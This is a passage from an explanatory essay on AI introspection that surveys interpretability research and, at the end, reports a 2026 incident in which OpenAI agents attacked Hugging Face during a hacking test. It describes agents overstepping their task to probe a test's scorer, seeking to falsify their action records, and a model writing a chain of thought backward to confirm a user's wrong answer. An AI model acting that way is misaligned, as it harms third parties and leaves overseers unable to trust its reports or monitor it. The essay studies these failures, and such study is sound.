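2. Other features respond to the last digits, 6 and 9. A feature for this pair of digits activates one for sums that end in 5.
3. The two paths meet. The number nearest 92 that ends in 5 is 95, and the model writes 95.

The two paths run in parallel, and neither carries the 1. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, its reply was that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. People explain addition this way in the texts the model was trained on.

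Like P.S.'s story about the chicken shed, the explanation is sensible but wrong about what happened. The cause of the mistake may be different. P.S.'s speaking hemisphere lacked the necessary information, but a language model can still use its activations from earlier in a conversation, so some trace of the two paths may have been available to it. During training, the model got a lot of practice explaining sums as people do, and probably none describing its own features.

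Whether "carrying the one" is a correct answer depends on what the questioner wanted to know. It is correct for a child who asks how to get 95, because it shows why 95 is right. It is false only as an account of how the model got 95. Many adults would also say they carry the one, even for sums they answer from memory.

A second case is more worrying, because the written steps look like the calculation itself. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's summary of the work, describes how Claude worked backward from a user's answer. The problem was to multiply the cosine of a large number by 5, and the user had said that he got 4. Claude could not work out the cosine, so it divided 4 by 5 and wrote that the cosine was about 0.8. Someone who read only the chain of thought would have seen a calculation that appeared to confirm the user's answer.

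### Detecting a planted concept

To test whether a model can ever report its internal states correctly, researchers need to know what those states are. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic put known concepts into a model's activations. He asked the model about a word, such as "bread", recorded its activations, and subtracted its average activations for many other words. He "injected" the concept by adding the resulting pattern to the model's activations in an unrelated conversation. He told the model that he might inject a thought and asked whether it noticed one.

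In one trial, he injected a pattern for text in capital letters, and the model reported a thought related to loudness or shouting. The model had not yet written anything about either, so it could not have inferred the concept from its own words.

Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two most successful models, detected and named the injected concept in about 20 per cent of trials when the injection was at the best strength and layer. It never claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials with no injection, which matters because a model that always reported a thought would appear to detect every injection. But it failed in about 80 per cent of trials with an injection, so its reports are not a reliable way to detect one. The model detected nothing when the injection was too weak and often became incoherent when it was too strong.

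Lindsey also ran an experiment that resembles choice blindness. He put a word that didn't fit into the model's answer, such as "bread" in a conversation about a painting, and asked the model whether it had meant to write it. Normally, the model answered that the word was an accident. When he injected the concept of bread into the activations from before the word appeared, the model more often accepted the word as its own and invented a reason for it. It was apparently checking the word against an earlier internal state, which is a kind of self-knowledge, but the reason it gave was false.

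### Reporting decision weights

Plunkett, Morris and colleagues tested something closer to a credit officer's reasons. They trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to choose between options such as homes, loans and holidays, using weights the researchers had picked at random for the options' features. The training examples included the choices but not the weights. The researchers then asked the models how much each feature mattered.

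The models' stated weights correlated at about 0.5 with the weights that had guided their training. After the researchers taught the models to report their weights accurately for some kinds of choice, the correlation for other kinds rose to about 0.75, not far below the figures for people choosing homes.

The weights were random, which rules out the simplest explanation of an accurate report, that the models guessed the weights from common sense. Nisbett and Wilson's outsider, who knows only what usually matters to people, would have done no better than chance.

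### What an outsider could know

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), Siyuan Song, Harvey Lederman and colleagues argue that a model's report about itself, even if accurate, counts as introspection only if the model gets the information more reliably than an outside observer could with the same amount of computation or less. Their example is *temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. A model may correctly report a high temperature because the text it has just written is odd, but an observer could infer the same thing from that text. And a model that has written something wild on request will tend to report a high temperature whatever the setting.

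The decision-weight results are less clear by this standard. An observer who had seen the thousands of training choices could have calculated the weights, probably more accurately than the models reported them. The models might also have simulated a few choices and described the pattern, but an observer with access to the model could do the same. That would be self-knowledge by inference, which Carruthers thinks is the only way people know their own decisions.

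Some comparisons do favour the model over the outsider. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o and a version of Llama 3 to predict how the Llama model would respond to various questions. They report that Llama was right 48.5 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 31.8 per cent, though both had trained on the same record of Llama's behaviour. The advantage did not extend to more complex tasks. Mayne and colleagues likewise found that a model's explanations of its own answers were more useful for predicting its behaviour than explanations by other models, including stronger ones.

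*Introspective Coupling* (2026) distinguishes a model's self-knowledge from what it has memorised. The researchers first record how a model's answers change when they remove a cue from the prompt. They then train the model to state these effects while trying to keep its behaviour the same, but the behaviour still shifts. This lets them check whether the model's explanations fit the original model, which supplied all the training answers, or the current one. The explanations fit the current model, tracking what the paper's subtitle calls "behavioral change despite fixed supervision".

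An outsider who had memorised the training answers would have kept describing the old model. This is good evidence that a model's explanations depend partly on whatever produces its behaviour. It doesn't show that the model observes that process, because explaining and acting share many weights, and changing those weights could affect both.

### Putting activations into words

Researchers can use an *activation verbaliser*, a language model that describes another model's activations in words, instead of relying on that model's own account. In a common design, they insert an activation where the verbaliser would normally receive a word, then ask a question about the activation, such as what the other model is planning. They train the verbaliser on activations whose contents they already know, so they can't be sure how well it describes the unfamiliar ones they most want to understand.

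A *natural language autoencoder* does not need known descriptions. It works like a sparse autoencoder but uses a passage of text in place of a list of features. One model writes a description of an activation, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training scores the pair by how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original. If the description leaves out something important, the two should match less closely.

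A description can score well and still contain false sentences. The first model could add a false detail that the second ignores, or the two could develop a private code in which a phrase about the weather stands for something unrelated. Researchers would notice either problem only if they checked the description against something other than the score.

Verbalisers can also produce a plausible description while using little information from the activation. In 2025, Millicent Li and colleagues showed that a verbaliser can pass some of the usual tests without access to the other model's activations. In further experiments, the descriptions often reflected information from the verbaliser rather than from the other model. If a verbaliser describes a loan model as thinking about an applicant's poor neighbourhood, it may have recovered only the address from the activation and added the fact that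 the neighbourhood is poor.

### The Jacobian lens

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) use a more recent tool to look for the words that an activation would make a model more likely to write, either immediately or later. The tool doesn't use a second model to write anything. For each layer of the model, the researchers calculate a *Jacobian*, a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly, and average it over a thousand texts.

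Averaging across texts separates an activation's general tendency to make a model say something from its effect in one text. Suppose raising one number in an activation raises the score for "spider" by 4 in one text and by 2 in another. It also raises the score for "the" by 6 in the first text and lowers it by 6 in the second. The averages are 3 for "spider" and 0 for "the", so the lens connects that number with spiders.

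To read an activation **h**, the researchers calculate

softmax(*U* · norm(*J***h**))

where *J* is the averaged table, "norm" rescales the result, *U* is the model's own table for turning its final activations into word scores, and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. The output is a ranked list of words. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the list included "spider", although that word was in neither the question nor the answer.

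Each word has its own direction in the activations, and the researchers next swapped the strengths of two words while leaving everything else unchanged. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. In another test, the model had to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" appeared in the reading, and when the researchers swapped it with "rugby", the model named rugby.

In a more demanding test, the researchers checked whether these directions matter more than the rest of the activation. They split the pattern for a concept into the part that the lens directions capture and a remainder. The captured part made up only about 6 or 7 per cent of the pattern's variation, yet swapping it alone put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for swapping the remainder. The researchers made both changes equally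 large. When they swapped the remainder and also held the lens directions at their original values, the effect fell to zero.

The captured part also mattered for reasoning. In 90 questions that needed an unspoken intermediate step, such as identifying the spider, swapping this part changed the answer as expected 61 per cent of the time. Swapping the remainder did so 28 per cent of the time, and only 6 per cent when the researchers kept that swap from affecting the lens directions.

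Gurnee and colleagues also ran a version of Lindsey's test, injecting single lens directions while the model read the question. The model named the injected concept in most trials. These experiments are the best evidence so far that some of what a model reports about itself comes from the states it reasons with.

A training experiment supports this too. The researchers taught a model what to say if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect on ethical principles. Its behaviour then improved in conversations where nobody interrupted it. Removing the lens directions for words such as "honest" largely undid the improvement.

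### What the lens misses

The lens can show a word that plays no part in what the model is doing. In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared in the readings for every task. The researchers swapped it for "French". Asked which language the passage was in, the model then answered French, and asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Someone who saw only the readings might have thought the model used "Spanish" in the same way for every task.

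Conversely, the model may be using information even when no word for it appears in the readings. It could continue a text with lines of a fixed width, which requires keeping count of characters, although no numbers appeared in the readings. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear. Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed its answer from 46 to 65 but didn't affect where it broke lines in the first task.

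This may help to explain the mistake about carrying the one. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49. The result of each step was in a form the model could report, but the way it performs a single addition may not be, as with the characters in a line. Nisbett and Wilson drew a similar distinction between mental content and mental process.

The lens finds only concepts that a single token can express, shows little that makes sense in the first third of the layers, and accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activations. A word can also appear in it just because someone mentioned it. When the researchers told the model to ignore a concept, the concept appeared more often than when they gave no instruction. The lens also has the weakness that Chalmers found in any list of concepts. If "manipulate" appeared, the lens wouldn't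 show whether the model planned to manipulate someone or had just read a warning against it.

The lens does provide some support for reading chains of thought. When researchers suppressed the most active lens directions, the model's performance on maths problems fell much less if it could write out the steps than if it had to answer directly. The written steps seem to have replaced internal ones and helped the model reach its answers. Anthropic adds that a model without these directions could still hold a normal conversation, but lost its more demanding abilities.

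### What the Hugging Face agents wanted

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while they were supposed to be taking a test of hacking skills. Investigators from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, went to OpenAI and studied about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and chains of thought. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than stealing the answers, which was the obvious explanation.

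The investigators had AI systems read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label the motives each one expressed. An agent could have several. The labels included:

| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts at the test | 89 |
| Resources that might be generally useful | 66 |
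| Seeing what they could find | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The systems also chose a main motive for each agent. They chose understanding the scorer for about 60 per cent of agents, and finding solutions or earlier records for about 30 per cent. METR warns that these motives were hard to separate, since an agent might have wanted the records to learn about the scorer. The investigators had no time to check the labels carefully.

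Other evidence supports the conclusion. The agents had already found a way to produce answers that the test would have accepted. They didn't simply hand these in, because they believed that the scorer would also read the record of their work and reject answers they had obtained improperly. OpenAI had set up no such check. Many agents were also confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. A desire to pass, combined with a false belief about the scorer, therefore explains their behaviour much better than a desire for the answers does.

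The agents' reasoning also included things that a system trying to impress a reader would probably have left out. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical before joining in. They showed a strong interest in falsifying the records of their actions, but METR saw no similar interest in disguising their reasoning. The investigators suggest this may be because OpenAI tries not to train its models on their chains of thought.

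The agents could still have been influenced by things they didn't mention. According to one researcher, their training had included cooperating with other agents. This might have made them join whatever the others were doing, just as a hint can change a model's answer without appearing in its explanation. METR found that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and just hoped to find something interesting, so a label such as "wanted information about the scorer" may make their motives look more definite than they were.

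The analysis is also open to doubt because the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 per cent of the agents involved. It often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading and described harmful acts too charitably. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but wasn't confident that it could detect them.

Google DeepMind's researchers had clarified the shutdown results by changing the instructions and running the test again. A similar experiment would tell new agents that nobody would check how they obtained their answers. If METR is right about the motive, most of them should hand in the answers they have and not attack Hugging Face. METR could not try this on the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the attack. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its models' reasoning text had become less dependable for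 monitoring, which makes such experiments more important.
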